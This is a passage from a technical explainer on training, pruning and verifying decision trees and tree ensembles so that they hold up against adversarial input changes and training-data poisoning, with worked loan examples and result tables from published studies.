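The gains in exact radius were large for single trees and more mixed for boosted ones. The table gives averages over correctly classified test inputs, with attributes scaled to run from 0 to 1:

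| Model and data set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Exact radius, ordinary | Exact radius, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree, breast cancer | 94.2% | 94.8% | 0.173 | 0.463 |
| Single tree, diabetes | 74.7% | 68.8% | 0.060 | 0.203 |
| Single tree, ionosphere (radar signals) | 92.9% | 98.6% | 0.096 | 0.358 |
| 80 boosted trees, Cod-RNA | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| 1,000 boosted trees, digits 2 and 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

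Chen and colleagues suggest that where accuracy rose, the robust score had acted as regularization. It is never higher than the ordinary score, so it makes the algorithm less likely to split. They also tested whether growing shallower trees would work as well as robust training. On handwritten digits, ordinary boosted ensembles were far less robust than robustly trained ones at every depth they tried.

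### Choosing the attacker, and relabelling the leaves

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, replace the search for the worst moves with a formula. Their algorithm, GROOT, uses Gini impurity and lets the user choose how far, in which direction and for which class cases can move. Let L and R be the numbers of cases that are certain to stay left and right, with subscripts for the class, and let I₁ be the number of class-1 cases that can cross. If only class 1 moves, the adversary does the most damage by placing

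x = (L₀(R₁ + I₁) − L₁R₀) / (L₀ + R₀)

of the I₁ cases on the left, after rounding x and keeping it between 0 and I₁. This takes constant time per threshold, and training takes time proportional to n log n. Vos and Verwer report that GROOT is two orders of magnitude faster than TREANT, a method that accepts attackers with rules and budgets like those of TreeCert.

Which splits survive pruning can depend on the assumed attacker. An applicant who deserves a loan has no reason to understate savings, so a bank might assume that the attacker can move only rejected cases, and only upwards. In the low-income half, only the applicant at 5.8 can then cross the threshold. The formula gives (2 · 1 − 15 · 2) / 4 = −7, which becomes 0, so the adversary moves that applicant to the right. The information gain falls to 0.140 instead of zero. With a minimum gain of 0.1, the savings test would stay, and A's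 radius would still be 0.1.

Greedy methods choose one split at a time, so they can fail on data like the example in which exactly one attribute must be high. In *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, Vos and Verwer (2021) instead optimised the whole tree at once with a MILP or satisfiability solver, and found that greedy methods usually come close to the optimum. Vos and Verwer (2022) later summarised results on eight data sets, where average accuracy under attack was 38.8% for ordinary trees, 69.2% for TREANT and 71.4% for one of the optimal versions. Most of the improvement comes from taking the attack into account, and very little from finding the best tree. In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) look for a compromise between greedy and global optimisation, also in O(n log n) time.

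A bank can also make a finished tree more robust by changing only its leaf labels, as Vos and Verwer show in *Adversarially Robust Decision Tree Relabeling* (2023). If two training cases of opposite classes can both reach the same leaf under attack, no labelling can protect both. The method links every such pair and finds the smallest set of cases whose removal leaves no links. It then labels each leaf to match the remaining cases. Finding this set is hard for graphs in general but takes polynomial time here, because every link joins a rejected case to a granted one.

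In the low-income half of the example, all 4 granted cases can reach the lower left leaf, where they conflict with all 16 rejected ones. The method gives up the 4 granted cases. The rejected applicant at 5.8 can reach the upper left leaf, so that leaf changes to rejection, and the savings test no longer does anything. In the high-income half, the method gives up the two rejected cases above the threshold and changes no labels. The result is the same tree that the robust gain produced:

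| Tree | Correct, of 40 | Correct under any change up to 0.5 | A's radius | B's radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36 | 33 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Pruned at an ordinary gain of 0.27 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Pruned at a robust gain of 0.2, or relabelled | 34 | 34 | 2 | 2 |

On ten public data sets, Vos and Verwer compared relabelling with cost-complexity pruning, a standard method that trades errors against the number of leaves. Both made trees smaller, but cost-complexity pruning gave better ordinary accuracy, while relabelling gave better accuracy under attack. Relabelling also improved GROOT-trained trees by up to 20%, because robust greedy methods assign poor labels more often as trees get deeper.

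### How training choices affect robustness and verification time

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* compares eight ways of training ensembles on six data sets. It first measures how large an attack must be to reduce an ordinary forest's accuracy by about a tenth. On census, credit and fraud data, smaller attacks had this effect when the trees were deeper. The ionosphere data showed no clear pattern. Limiting depth therefore helps on some data, but not reliably.

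The table shows the accuracy of four of the methods without and with an attack. The robust-split forest uses the four-arrangement shortcut of Chen and colleagues. Robust Boost is the boosting method from *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

| Data set | Ordinary forest | Robust-split forest | GROOT forest | Robust Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.92, 0.83 | 0.94, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.92, 0.90 |
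| German credit | 0.73, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.70, 0.69 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| Payment fraud | 0.77, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.78 |

According to the study, a model can look robust by mostly predicting the larger class. In the German credit data, 70% of the cases belong to one class, so no method does much better under attack than always predicting that class. In the ionosphere data, the larger class makes up only 64% of the cases, and the improvement is real. Tuning the size of an ordinary forest for robustness sometimes worked as well as robust training.

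The study also concludes that Chen and colleagues' boosted trees did not improve robustness, but offers no explanation. Its results are less clear-cut, because accuracy under attack on the fraud data rose from 0.03 with ordinary boosted trees to 0.41 with theirs.

Forests that train quickly can still be slow to verify. On the fraud data, training took 2.5 seconds for the GROOT forest and 47 minutes for Robust Boost. Forests trained with GROOT or robust splits took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train, about as long as ordinary forests, while Robust Boost took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. Verification time also matters during training, because choosing a model's settings for robustness requires verifying every candidate.

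### Deleting conditions without changing any answer

Shortening the rules that people read from a tree, without changing the tree itself, leaves every certificate intact. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Relevance-Aware Rule*. In the full loan tree, the upper left leaf gives the rule "if income is at most 5 and savings are above 6, grant". The tree grants every application with savings above 6, so the income condition is unnecessary. The condition "income above 5" in the rule for the lower right leaf is also unnecessary.

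Suppose a split has a leaf on one side and a subtree on the other. Hong and colleagues prove that if a leaf inside the subtree has the same class as the leaf outside it, the condition that leads into the subtree can safely be deleted from the inner leaf's rule. An input that fails the deleted condition lands in the outer leaf and gets the same answer. One can delete all such conditions from a rule at once, because an input that leaves the path at any of them immediately reaches a leaf of the right class.

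This test finds nothing in the loan tree, because both children of the root are splits. It does work on an equivalent tree that tests savings first:

- savings above 6: grant
- savings at most 3: reject
- savings in between: grant if income is above 5, otherwise reject

The third line contains two leaves. The condition "savings at most 6" is unnecessary for the leaf that grants, and "savings above 3" is unnecessary for the leaf that rejects. The shortened rules overlap, but they give the same decision wherever they do.

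Since no answer changes, every exact radius stays the same and the bank doesn't need to verify anything again. Shorter rules can make a certificate easier to see. B's original leaf box ends 0.1 away, at an income of 5. The rule "savings at most 3: reject" also covers B, and its edge is 2 away, which is B's exact radius.

Hong and colleagues also propose a broader method based on class proportions. If a split raises the share of approvals on one side, it must lower it on the other. A condition is suspicious if it leads to the side where the leaf's own class becomes rarer. In the loan tree, this identifies exactly the two superfluous income conditions. Deleting them still requires a proof, which follows from monotonicity. The tree grants a loan to anyone with savings above 6 and an income of at most 5, and a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection, so the tree must grant a loan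 to anyone with savings above 6, whatever their income.

When no such proof is available, the broader method deletes a suspicious condition if doing so changes the share of training cases that match the rule's class by no more than a set tolerance. These deletions can change predictions. Hong and colleagues compared both methods with two older ones on depth-6 trees built for eight data sets with CART, a standard greedy algorithm. One older method, by Izza and colleagues, checks each deletion against the fitted tree. The other, published by Quinlan in 1987, uses statistical tests.

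| Method | Conditions deleted | Test cases with conflicting rules | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring leaf | 8.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Izza and colleagues | 10.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Class proportions, with tolerance | 27.3% | 2.3% | +0.6 |
| Quinlan | 63.6% | 55.4% | +1.0 |

The last two methods improve accuracy slightly, but certificates for the original tree do not apply to the rules they produce. Verification also becomes harder because when rules conflict, the answer depends on which rule takes priority.

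### Accuracy guarantees that assume independent attributes

Pruning by information gain relies on gain being a good guide to which tests matter. Most proofs that greedy growth produces accurate trees require a strong assumption about the data. Moshkovitz and colleagues list five papers, published between 2004 and 2020, that assume either uniformly distributed inputs or independent attributes.

Information gain can be misleading when attributes are correlated, because an attribute with no influence on the class can still have gain. If the attributes are independent, this happens only through chance variation in the sample. Suppose the right decision depends on income alone, but 16 of 20 high earners have high savings and only 4 of 20 low earners do. A savings test at the root then gains 0.278 bits.

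Moshkovitz and colleagues replace independence with the assumption that a weighted sum of the attributes separates the classes with a margin γ. They scale the attributes to run from −1 to 1 and reverse the sign of any attribute where necessary, so that the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The sum w·x is then at least γ for every positive case and at most −γ for every negative one.

At least one single test must therefore do better than guessing. Suppose an attribute is chosen at random with probabilities w and a threshold at random between −1 and 1, and the test predicts "positive" if the attribute reaches the threshold. A case x gets a positive prediction with probability (1 + w·x)/2, so the random test is right on each case with probability at least ½ + γ/2. At least one test must then do about that well on average. The argument does not depend on how the attributes vary together,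 and it also applies inside every node because the cases that reach a node still satisfy the assumption.

An earlier theorem by Kearns and Mansour then shows that an algorithm like CART reaches an error of at most ε with a tree of size

1/ε^O(1/γ²)

however many attributes there are. The result shows that greedy growth can succeed without independence, but the bound is far too large to predict the size of a real tree. On a breast-cancer data set, Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove 3% of the cases to make the classes separable, and the margin was still only 0.0003, so 1/γ² is about 11 million.

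The guarantee also covers only accuracy and size. A tree grown this way can still be fragile, so Moshkovitz and colleagues use points tables for robustness. They first shift every training case by τ in all attributes, towards the opposite class. Their tables are monotone, so a table that classifies a shifted case correctly is also correct for every input within L-infinity distance τ of the original.

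These tables had the largest average radius, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 data sets, but their accuracy was sometimes much lower. On the diabetes data, a table used about two conditions on average and was right 65% of the time, the same as always predicting the larger class. A tree with robust splits was right 73% of the time.

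## Pruning ensembles so that they can be verified quickly

Robust training makes an ensemble harder to fool but not necessarily easier to verify. Forests with robust splits took about as long to verify as ordinary ones. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2023) proposes verifiable learning, which means training only models of a kind that a fast algorithm can verify exactly. Verification is NP-complete for ensembles in general, but it can still be easy for a restricted class.

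One method for making forests faster to verify removes whole trees, rather than individual splits, and moves some thresholds in the trees it keeps. Most ensemble pruning has a different aim. For example, *PINE* (2026) shrinks an ensemble while guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that a future input will get the same answer as it would from the original ensemble.

### How far apart the thresholds must be

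Trees get in each other's way when they test the same attribute at nearby thresholds. The spread of an ensemble, ψ, is the smallest such gap:

ψ = min |v − v′|

where v and v′ are thresholds on the same attribute in two different trees. If an attacker's budget is k, meaning that the total change can have a size of at most k, the ensemble is large-spread when

ψ > 2k

Thresholds inside one tree can be as close together as they like, and trees that share no attributes always meet the condition.

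Suppose a bank adds two trees to the loan tree and lets the three vote. One new tree grants a loan if income is above 7.5, and the other grants one if savings are above 8.5. The loan tree tests income at 5 and savings at 3 and 6. The smallest gap between thresholds on the same feature in different trees is therefore 2.5, so the ensemble is large-spread for any budget below 1.25.

The definition works for L-infinity, L1 and L2 distance. Under L0 distance, which counts how many attributes change, not by how much, no gap is wide enough, so the trees cannot share attributes. In *Feature partitioning for robust tree ensembles and their certification in adversarial scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2021) had already trained ensembles on separate groups of attributes.

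### Two thresholds one unit apart

The condition fails for the earlier pair of trees, whose thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5 are only 1 apart. With a budget of 1, they would have to be more than 2 apart. An attacker can flip either tree but not both at once, so counting flips tree by tree can wrongly flag an input as vulnerable.

With L1 distance, the error can go the other way. Suppose three trees decide on a loan by majority vote. One grants it when income is above 4.5, another when income is above 5.5, and the third when savings are above 8.5. All three reject an applicant with income 4.2 and savings 2, and an attacker can change the inputs by at most 1.4 in total. Flipping the two income trees separately takes changes of just over 0.3 and 1.3, which add up to more than the limit. But raising income by just over 1.3 flips both trees at once, so adding up the distances would certify a prediction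 that an attacker can change.

### Why the condition lets results combine

The proof has five steps:

1. With a budget of k, no attribute can change by more than k. A change in income can therefore cross a threshold only if the threshold lies within k of the applicant's income.
2. If two trees both had an income threshold that close, the two thresholds would lie within 2k of each other, which the condition forbids. So for any one applicant, at most one tree has income thresholds within reach, and the same goes for every other attribute.
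3. The cheapest way to flip a tree changes only attributes whose thresholds it has to cross. The cheapest flips of two different trees therefore change different attributes.
4. Making both sets of changes at once flips both trees, because neither set crosses a threshold in the other tree.
5. Conversely, any attack that flips several trees splits into separate parts, one for each tree, and no part can cost less than that tree's cheapest flip.

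The cheapest attack on a group of trees is thus the cheapest attack on each, carried out together. If c_i is the cost of flipping tree i, the total is

L-infinity: max c_i

L1: Σ c_i

L2: √(Σ c_i²)

### The algorithm for majority votes

In an ensemble with an odd number m of trees, an attacker needs (m + 1)/2 wrong votes to change a correct prediction. The verifier traverses each tree once and records the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it vote for the wrong class, which is zero if the tree already does. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have a size of at most k, the prediction is safe. Otherwise the verifier sorts the sizes, combines the (m + 1)/2 smallest, and compares the result with k.

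All three trees in the bank's large-spread ensemble reject an applicant with income 6.8 and savings 2.6. The loan tree flips if savings rise by just over 0.4, and the income tree flips if income rises by just over 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 1 can't flip the savings tree. Flipping the other two trees is enough to overturn the rejection, and requires a change of about 0.7 in L-infinity distance, 0.81 in L2 or 1.1 in L1. With a budget of 1, the rejection is therefore robust only against the L1 attacker.

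For N nodes in total, the walk takes O(N) time and the sorting takes O(m log m). The walk is this fast for any L_p distance because it keeps a single box for the whole tree and, at each test, updates only the tested attribute's contribution to the distance. For L-infinity distance, the sorting is unnecessary because flips that are each possible within the allowed distance are also possible together. A forest of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most about 12,800 nodes, so the number of steps is in the thousands, while there are about 10^182 ways to pick one leaf per tree.

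### Removing trees and moving thresholds

Training a large forest and keeping only trees that jointly satisfy the large-spread condition is difficult. Calzavara and colleagues prove that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard, because it amounts to finding a clique of that size in a graph. The approach also failed in their preliminary experiments with scikit-learn forests, where any two trees violated the condition, apparently because a few important attributes appear in most trees, often with the same thresholds.

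Their training procedure therefore combines pruning with repairs:

1. Train an ordinary random forest with two to six times as many trees as needed, and pick one tree at random to start the new ensemble.
2. From the remaining trees, take the one with the fewest attributes in conflict with the trees chosen so far.
3. For each pair of thresholds that are too close, draw a random amount, subtract it from the lower threshold and add it to the higher one. Repeat, because a repair can create new conflicts.
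4. Keep the tree if all conflicts are gone after at most 100 or 500 rounds, and otherwise discard it. Continue until the ensemble is large enough or the trees run out, in which case training fails.

With a budget of 1 and a random amount of 0.6, thresholds of 4.5 and 5.5 become 3.9 and 6.1, and the gap between them grows from 1 to 2.2. An applicant with an income of 6 now falls on the other side of the upper threshold and may lose a vote, because the leaves keep their labels. These shifts and the loss of good trees can reduce accuracy.

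When there are many attributes, it can help to divide them into groups, train a large-spread ensemble on each group and merge the results. Trees from different groups share no attributes, so they cannot conflict. On most data sets the best models did not use this step, but the larger web-spam models needed five or six groups.

### Accuracy, robustness and time

The researchers tested forests on images of T-shirts and dresses, handwritten 2s and 6s, malware and web spam. The table gives results for the largest L-infinity budget on each data set. They verified the ordinary forests with Silva, allowing one second per input, so some of the figures are ranges.

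| Data set and budget | Trees | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 0.015 | 25 | 93% | 91% | 60% | 88% |
| Clothing, 0.015 | 101 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits, 0.015 | 25 | 97% | 97% | 64% | 83% |
| Digits, 0.015 | 101 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware, 0.015 | 25 | 88% | 88% | 83% | 85% |
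| Malware, 0.015 | 101 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 25 | 90% | 89% | 78% | 85% |
| Web spam, 0.0006 | 101 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

Large-spread forests with few trees are almost as accurate as ordinary ones. They fall behind when they have more trees, because the trees have to share the same attributes. On malware, going from 25 to 101 trees adds ten points of accuracy to the ordinary forest and none to the large-spread one. On web spam, the larger large-spread forest is less accurate than the smaller one.

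Verified accuracy rises in every row, although the procedure isn't designed to increase it. When thresholds are far apart, a small change to the input can rarely flip the predictions of many trees. After pruning, the malware forests also relied less on a few numerical attributes and more on categorical and ordinal ones, whose values are so far apart that small changes don't cross any thresholds.

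CARVE, the verifier for large-spread forests, needed 129 seconds and 0.03 GB of memory for the whole test set of about 4,200 digit images. Silva, limited to one minute per image, took about four hours on the ordinary forest, used 64 GB and left 190 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes per image still left 166 undecided. The two tools checked different forests, so the comparison shows what a bank would gain by changing both its forest and its verifier, not how much faster CARVE would be than Silva on the same forest.

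Training time grows with the cube of the number of trees. Training took at most two and a half minutes for ensembles of up to 75 trees, but half an hour for the 101-tree web-spam model with the largest budget.

### Boosted trees

In a majority vote every tree counts the same, so an attacker should flip the cheapest ones. Leaves of boosted trees hold scores, and a cheap change may move the total very little while an expensive one moves it a lot. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, published at a security conference in 2025, treats this as an optimisation problem. For each leaf j of tree i that the attacker can reach, let c_ij be its cost and g_ij its gain, meaning how far it moves the score towards the wrong answer. The attacker wants to

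maximise Σ g_ij over the chosen leaves

with at most one leaf per tree and a total cost of at most k. The prediction is robust if the best total gain is too small to change the answer.

Under L-infinity distance, each attribute has its own limit, so attacking one tree doesn't use up the perturbation allowed for another. The verifier finds the reachable leaf in each tree that most helps the attacker and adds up the gains, which takes O(N) time. This sum is exact when the thresholds are far enough apart, whereas for ordinary ensembles it is only an upper bound on the attacker's total gain.

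With L1 or L2 distance, one limit applies to all changes combined, and the problem becomes NP-hard again. The proof for L1 uses the number puzzle from the earlier result on sensitivity, such as deciding whether some of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 add up to 11. Each number s gets its own attribute and a one-split tree that scores s if the attribute is above s and 0 otherwise. The applicant has 0.25 in every attribute, the L1 limit is 11, and the answer is positive if the total score is at least 11. Raising the attributes for 3 and 8 above their thresholds takes a total change of just over 2.75 + 7.75 = 10.5 and gives a score of exactly 11, so the attack succeeds. In general, the total change is less than 1 below the score, so an attack within the limit that scores at least 11 must score exactly 11. A similar construction works for L2, with thresholds close to the square roots of the numbers.

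Calzavara and colleagues also claim hardness for L0, but their reduction is invalid because it needs s attributes for each number s, so a 20-digit number would need about 10^20 of them. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time for L0, since an attacker can't change more attributes than there are.

The algorithm fills in a table. Let M(i, q) be the largest gain from the first i trees with a budget of q. Then M(i, q) is the larger of

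M(i − 1, q)

and the best value, over the leaves j of tree i with c_ij ≤ q, of

M(i − 1, q − c_ij) + g_ij

The first option leaves tree i alone, and the second attacks it. Suppose the score is −8, the L1 budget is 1, and attacking three trees would raise the score by 7, 5 and 4, using 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 of the budget. An attacker who starts with the largest gain raises the score to −1 and has 0.4 left, which is too little to attack either of the other trees. Using the table, the attacker would instead choose the second and third trees, which together raise the score by 9, to 1, and flip the prediction.

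The algorithm needs whole-number perturbation sizes, so the verifier measures them in tenths here and in smaller units when more precision is needed. For L2, it uses squared sizes. For m trees of depth D, the running time is proportional to m · k · 2^D, where k is the budget in those units. The algorithm is pseudo-polynomial because its running time grows with the size of the budget rather than its number of digits, so each extra decimal place in an L1 budget makes it take ten times as long. Rounding perturbation sizes down and the budget up keeps the result sound but can cause false alarms.

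Training boosted ensembles is simpler than training forests. The researchers changed LightGBM so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees cannot split the same attribute within 2k of it. Training may stop early when no permitted splits remain, but each new tree can still correct the errors of the earlier ones.

The next table compares the best ordinary boosted ensemble with the best large-spread one. The last column gives two times for verifying 500 inputs. The first is for an existing tool (Silva for L-infinity, a MILP solver otherwise) on an ordinary ensemble of the same size as the large-spread one, and the second is for the new verifier.

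| Data set and budget | Accuracy, ordinary and large-spread | Verified accuracy, ordinary | Verified accuracy, large-spread | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, L-infinity 0.015 | 97%, 97% | 47–89% | 88% | 3,448 s, 4 s |
| Digits, L-infinity 0.03 | 99%, 99% | 75–95% | 97% | 3 s, 3 s |
| Web spam, L-infinity 0.0008 | 99%, 99% | 61–97% | 96% | 2,142 s, 4 s |
| Web spam, 3 attributes (L0) | 99%, 96% | unknown | 79% | 902 s, 2 s |
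| Clothing, L1 0.15 | 97%, 96% | 72% | 66% | 39 s, 4 s |
| Web spam, L1 0.004 | 99%, 96% | unknown | 89% | 424 s, 5 s |

Despite the speedup elsewhere, the new verifier was slower than Silva on the digits with a budget of 0.01, taking 13 seconds to Silva's 1. The researchers have no clear explanation for why those models were so easy to verify. Boosting recovered most of the lost accuracy. With 101 trees on web spam and an L-infinity budget of 0.0006, the boosted ensemble reached an accuracy of 97% and a verified accuracy of 96%, compared with 85% and 82% for the voting forest.

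Only attributes an attacker can change need the gap. The researchers used this to detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, where some attributes are easy to fake. They checked three properties, one of which was that changing one of these attributes to any value moves the score by no more than a set amount. All three properties held for every test case, and each check took at most 12 seconds, even on a test set of 63,401 links. Accuracy fell by at most two points.

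### What a fixed budget costs

A bank has to choose k before training, and a large k restricts the tests that trees can make. With a budget of 1, trees added to the loan tree can test income only below 3 or above 7, and savings only below 1 or above 8. On a scale from 0 to 10, at most five trees can make useful tests of the same attribute. For pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.015 allows 34 trees to test the same pixel, but the radius of 0.2 at which Chen and colleagues verified their robust digit models would allow only three. All the good results above come from small L-infinity budgets.

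If the bank later finds that applicants can change more than it assumed, the fast algorithm is no longer guaranteed to be exact. For L-infinity distance, its certificates remain sound, though it may raise false alarms. For L1 and L2, the certificates may be false, as in the example of the applicant with income 4.2. The bank would then have to use a general verifier or train a new model. This problem does not arise if applicants can change less than the bank assumed.

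Calzavara and colleagues answer that training happens once, while verification may cover thousands of inputs, and that even their least accurate models do well above what always predicting the larger class would achieve. A large-spread ensemble was sometimes less robust than the ordinary one, as in the L1 test on clothing, but they point out that they had tuned it for accuracy alone. Fast verification makes it practical to check the robustness of every candidate during tuning, which is often too slow for ordinary ensembles.

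The researchers' answer is weaker for problems with more than two classes. The conference's reviewers noted that all the experiments use two classes, and that it is unclear how well the method would work with more. The researchers suggest the standard technique of splitting such a problem into yes-or-no questions, but Devos and colleagues showed that answering these separately can make a class seem reachable when it is not. There would also be less room for thresholds, because they would have to be far apart across the trees of both classes in each comparison.

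## Certifying predictions against changes in the training data

Large-spread ensembles are quick to verify, but their certificates, like all those described so far, take the trained model as given. If some of the bank's old loan records were fraudulent or wrongly labelled, correct records might have produced a different tree. A certificate against such errors proves that an applicant would get the same answer from every tree the learning algorithm could have grown.

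Let L(T) be the tree that algorithm L grows from training set T, and let Δ(T) contain all the altered training sets under consideration. The prediction for input x is robust if

L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every T′ in Δ(T)

The tree may change, as long as x still gets the same answer.

Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, developed the first sound method for proving that a prediction is robust to data poisoning. They assume that an attacker may have added up to n cases to the training set T. Because nobody knows which cases these are, Δ(T) contains every set that results from deleting up to n cases from T.

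### Too many training sets to try

Growing a tree from every possible altered training set and comparing the predictions is practical only when there are few such sets. For the 40 loan cases in the pruning example and up to two deletions, it takes 1 + 40 + 780 = 821 trees, which a computer can grow easily. For 1,000 cases and up to 10 deletions, it takes about 10^23 trees. At a million trees per second, growing them would take billions of years.

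### Growing all the trees at once

Antidote, a tool by Drews and colleagues, runs the learning algorithm once on a description of all the altered training sets. Like TreeCert and Silva, it uses abstract interpretation, but it describes sets of training sets rather than sets of inputs. Each description is a pair ⟨T, n⟩, which stands for every training set made by removing up to n cases from T. The pair is enough because a split's score depends only on the class counts on each side.

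Antidote also avoids building whole trees. It follows only the path that the input x would take:

1. For each candidate test, it computes a range that contains the test's impurity score on every altered training set. The score is the Gini impurity of each side times the number of cases there, added up over both sides, so lower is better.
2. It finds the lowest upper end among these ranges and keeps every test whose range starts at or below it. Any of these tests might be the best one on some altered set.
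3. For each test it keeps, it discards the cases that fall on the other side of the test from x. Up to n of the remaining cases may still be missing.
4. It repeats these steps down to the chosen depth, then computes a range for each class's share of the remaining cases. If the same class is certain to have the largest share on every path, the prediction is robust.

### One split with one removable case

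Suppose a bank trains a decision tree with a single test on data from 12 past applicants, and the test must be either "income at most 5" or "savings at most 3".

| Income | Savings | Rejected | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 5 | up to 3 | 4 | 0 |
| up to 5 | above 3 | 1 | 0 |
| above 5 | up to 3 | 2 | 1 |
| above 5 | above 3 | 0 | 4 |

The income test puts 5 rejected applicants on one side and 2 rejected and 5 granted applicants on the other, which gives it a score of 2.86. The savings test has a higher score, 3.31, so the algorithm chooses the income test.

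If one case may be missing, the low-income side still contributes zero, because everyone on it was rejected. On the high-income side, the share of rejections lies between 1/6 and 2/6, and the share of approvals between 4/6 and 5/6. Gini impurity is twice the product of the two shares, so it lies between 2 · 1/6 · 4/6 = 0.22 and 2 · 2/6 · 5/6 = 0.56. Multiplying by 6 to 7 cases gives a score between 1.33 and 3.89. The same calculation for the savings test gives a range from 0 to 4.83.

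The ranges overlap, so Antidote keeps both tests. It is right to do so, because deleting either of the two applicants whom the savings test misclassifies would make savings the better test. Three new applicants show what follows:

| Income, savings | Share granted if the test is income | Share granted if the test is savings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9, 1 (applicant B) | 0 | 0 to 1/6 | certified rejection |
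| 9, 9 | 4/6 to 5/6 | 3/4 to 1 | certified approval |
| 8, 2 | 4/6 to 5/6 | 0 to 1/6 | no certificate |

Changes to the training data could make the tree test a different attribute, but B would still be rejected. Whether the bank grants the third applicant's loan can depend on a single old record.

The method can also fail to certify a prediction that is robust. The true range for the income test is only 1.67 to 2.86, but interval arithmetic multiplies the extremes of the two shares as if they could occur together. Suppose the bank also allows a test on age, with 4 rejected and 2 granted applicants on the younger side and 3 of each on the older side. The computed range for this test is 2.8 to 8.16, so Antidote keeps it, although no single deletion could make it the best. If B is on the older side, where the classes are tied, Antidote can no longer certify the prediction for B.

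### Merging the paths or keeping them apart

After each split, Antidote has one description for every test it kept. A fast version merges these into a single description, which must allow for enough missing cases to cover all the originals. For the applicant with income 9 and savings 9, the income test leaves seven cases and the savings test leaves five, with four in common. The merged description has eight cases, of which up to four may be missing. Approvals could then make up as little as a quarter of the cases, so the fast version can't certify the prediction. A slower version keeps the descriptions separate and can certify it, but the number of descriptions can multiply at every level of the tree.

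Drews and colleagues compared the slower and faster versions on 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7, using 13,007 training images. With trees of depth 3 and up to 64 malicious training images, the slower version certified 52 predictions and took 32 seconds on average, while the faster version certified 15 and took 0.7 seconds. At depth 4, the slower version's average rose to 933 seconds.

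Greyscale images were harder to certify because the algorithm places thresholds midway between neighbouring values, so deleting a case can create a new threshold. At depth 2, Antidote still certified 38 of 100 greyscale images against 64 malicious training images, which covers more than 10^174 training sets. At depth 3, the slower version ran out of time on every image, even when only 0.05% of the training data could be malicious.

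### Missing, mislabelled and fake records

Fake records are only one way in which loan data can be wrong. A bank may have turned down some people unfairly, or failed to record applicants from some neighbourhoods. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended Antidote so that users can describe the errors they suspect. The main change is in how the tool computes the range for a class's share. If a node has N cases, c of them in the class, the ranges are:

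| Suspected error | Lowest share | Highest share | Six rejections in seven cases, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| m cases missing from the data | c / (N + m) | (c + m) / (N + m) | 6/8 to 7/8 |
| l labels wrong | (c − l) / N | (c + l) / N | 5/7 to 1 |
| k cases fake | (c − k) / (N − k) | c / (N − k) | 5/6 to 1 |

The formulas apply as long as the node has enough cases of each class to change, and every share must stay between 0 and 1. When cases are missing, it is impossible to try every possible training set, because a missing applicant could have had any income and so there are infinitely many sets.

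Users can combine these errors and restrict them to a group. For example, a bank might suspect that it wrongly rejected up to 1% of the women in its records. If only rejections can be wrong, the share in the second row of the table lies between 5/7 and 6/7. Narrower assumptions allow more certificates, but a certificate means little if its assumption is wrong.

The next table shows the percentage of test predictions that Meyer and colleagues certified. The columns give the size of the error as a share of the training data.

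| Data set and tree depth | Error | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, depth 1 | missing | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| Drug use, depth 1 | wrong labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), depth 1 | missing | 89.0 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), depth 1 | wrong labels | 81.9 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Census income, depth 2 | missing | 96.0 | 72.8 | 60.9 | out of memory |
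| Census income, depth 2 | wrong labels | 95.8 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory |
| Digits 1 and 7, depth 2 | missing | 100 | 93 | 88 | 68 |
| Digits 1 and 7, depth 2 | wrong labels | 100 | 88 | 70 | 38 |

Wrong labels do more damage than missing cases because flipping a label amounts to deleting one case and adding another with the opposite label.

Deeper trees are much harder to certify. The percentages below are for wrong labels:

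| Share of labels wrong | COMPAS, depth 1, 2, 3 | Drug use, depth 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71.5, 51.5, 34.0 | 94.5, 83.8, 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 47.8, 27.7, 23.9 | 94.5, 55.9, 4.5 |
| 1% | 3.0, 0.7, 0 | 7.1, 0.8, 0 |

Meyer and colleagues explain that the proof must allow for the possibility that all the errors are in the branch the input takes. If the root splits the data in half, an error rate of 0.1% becomes 0.2% in each branch, and it doubles again at the next even split.

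### Why near-ties make certification fail

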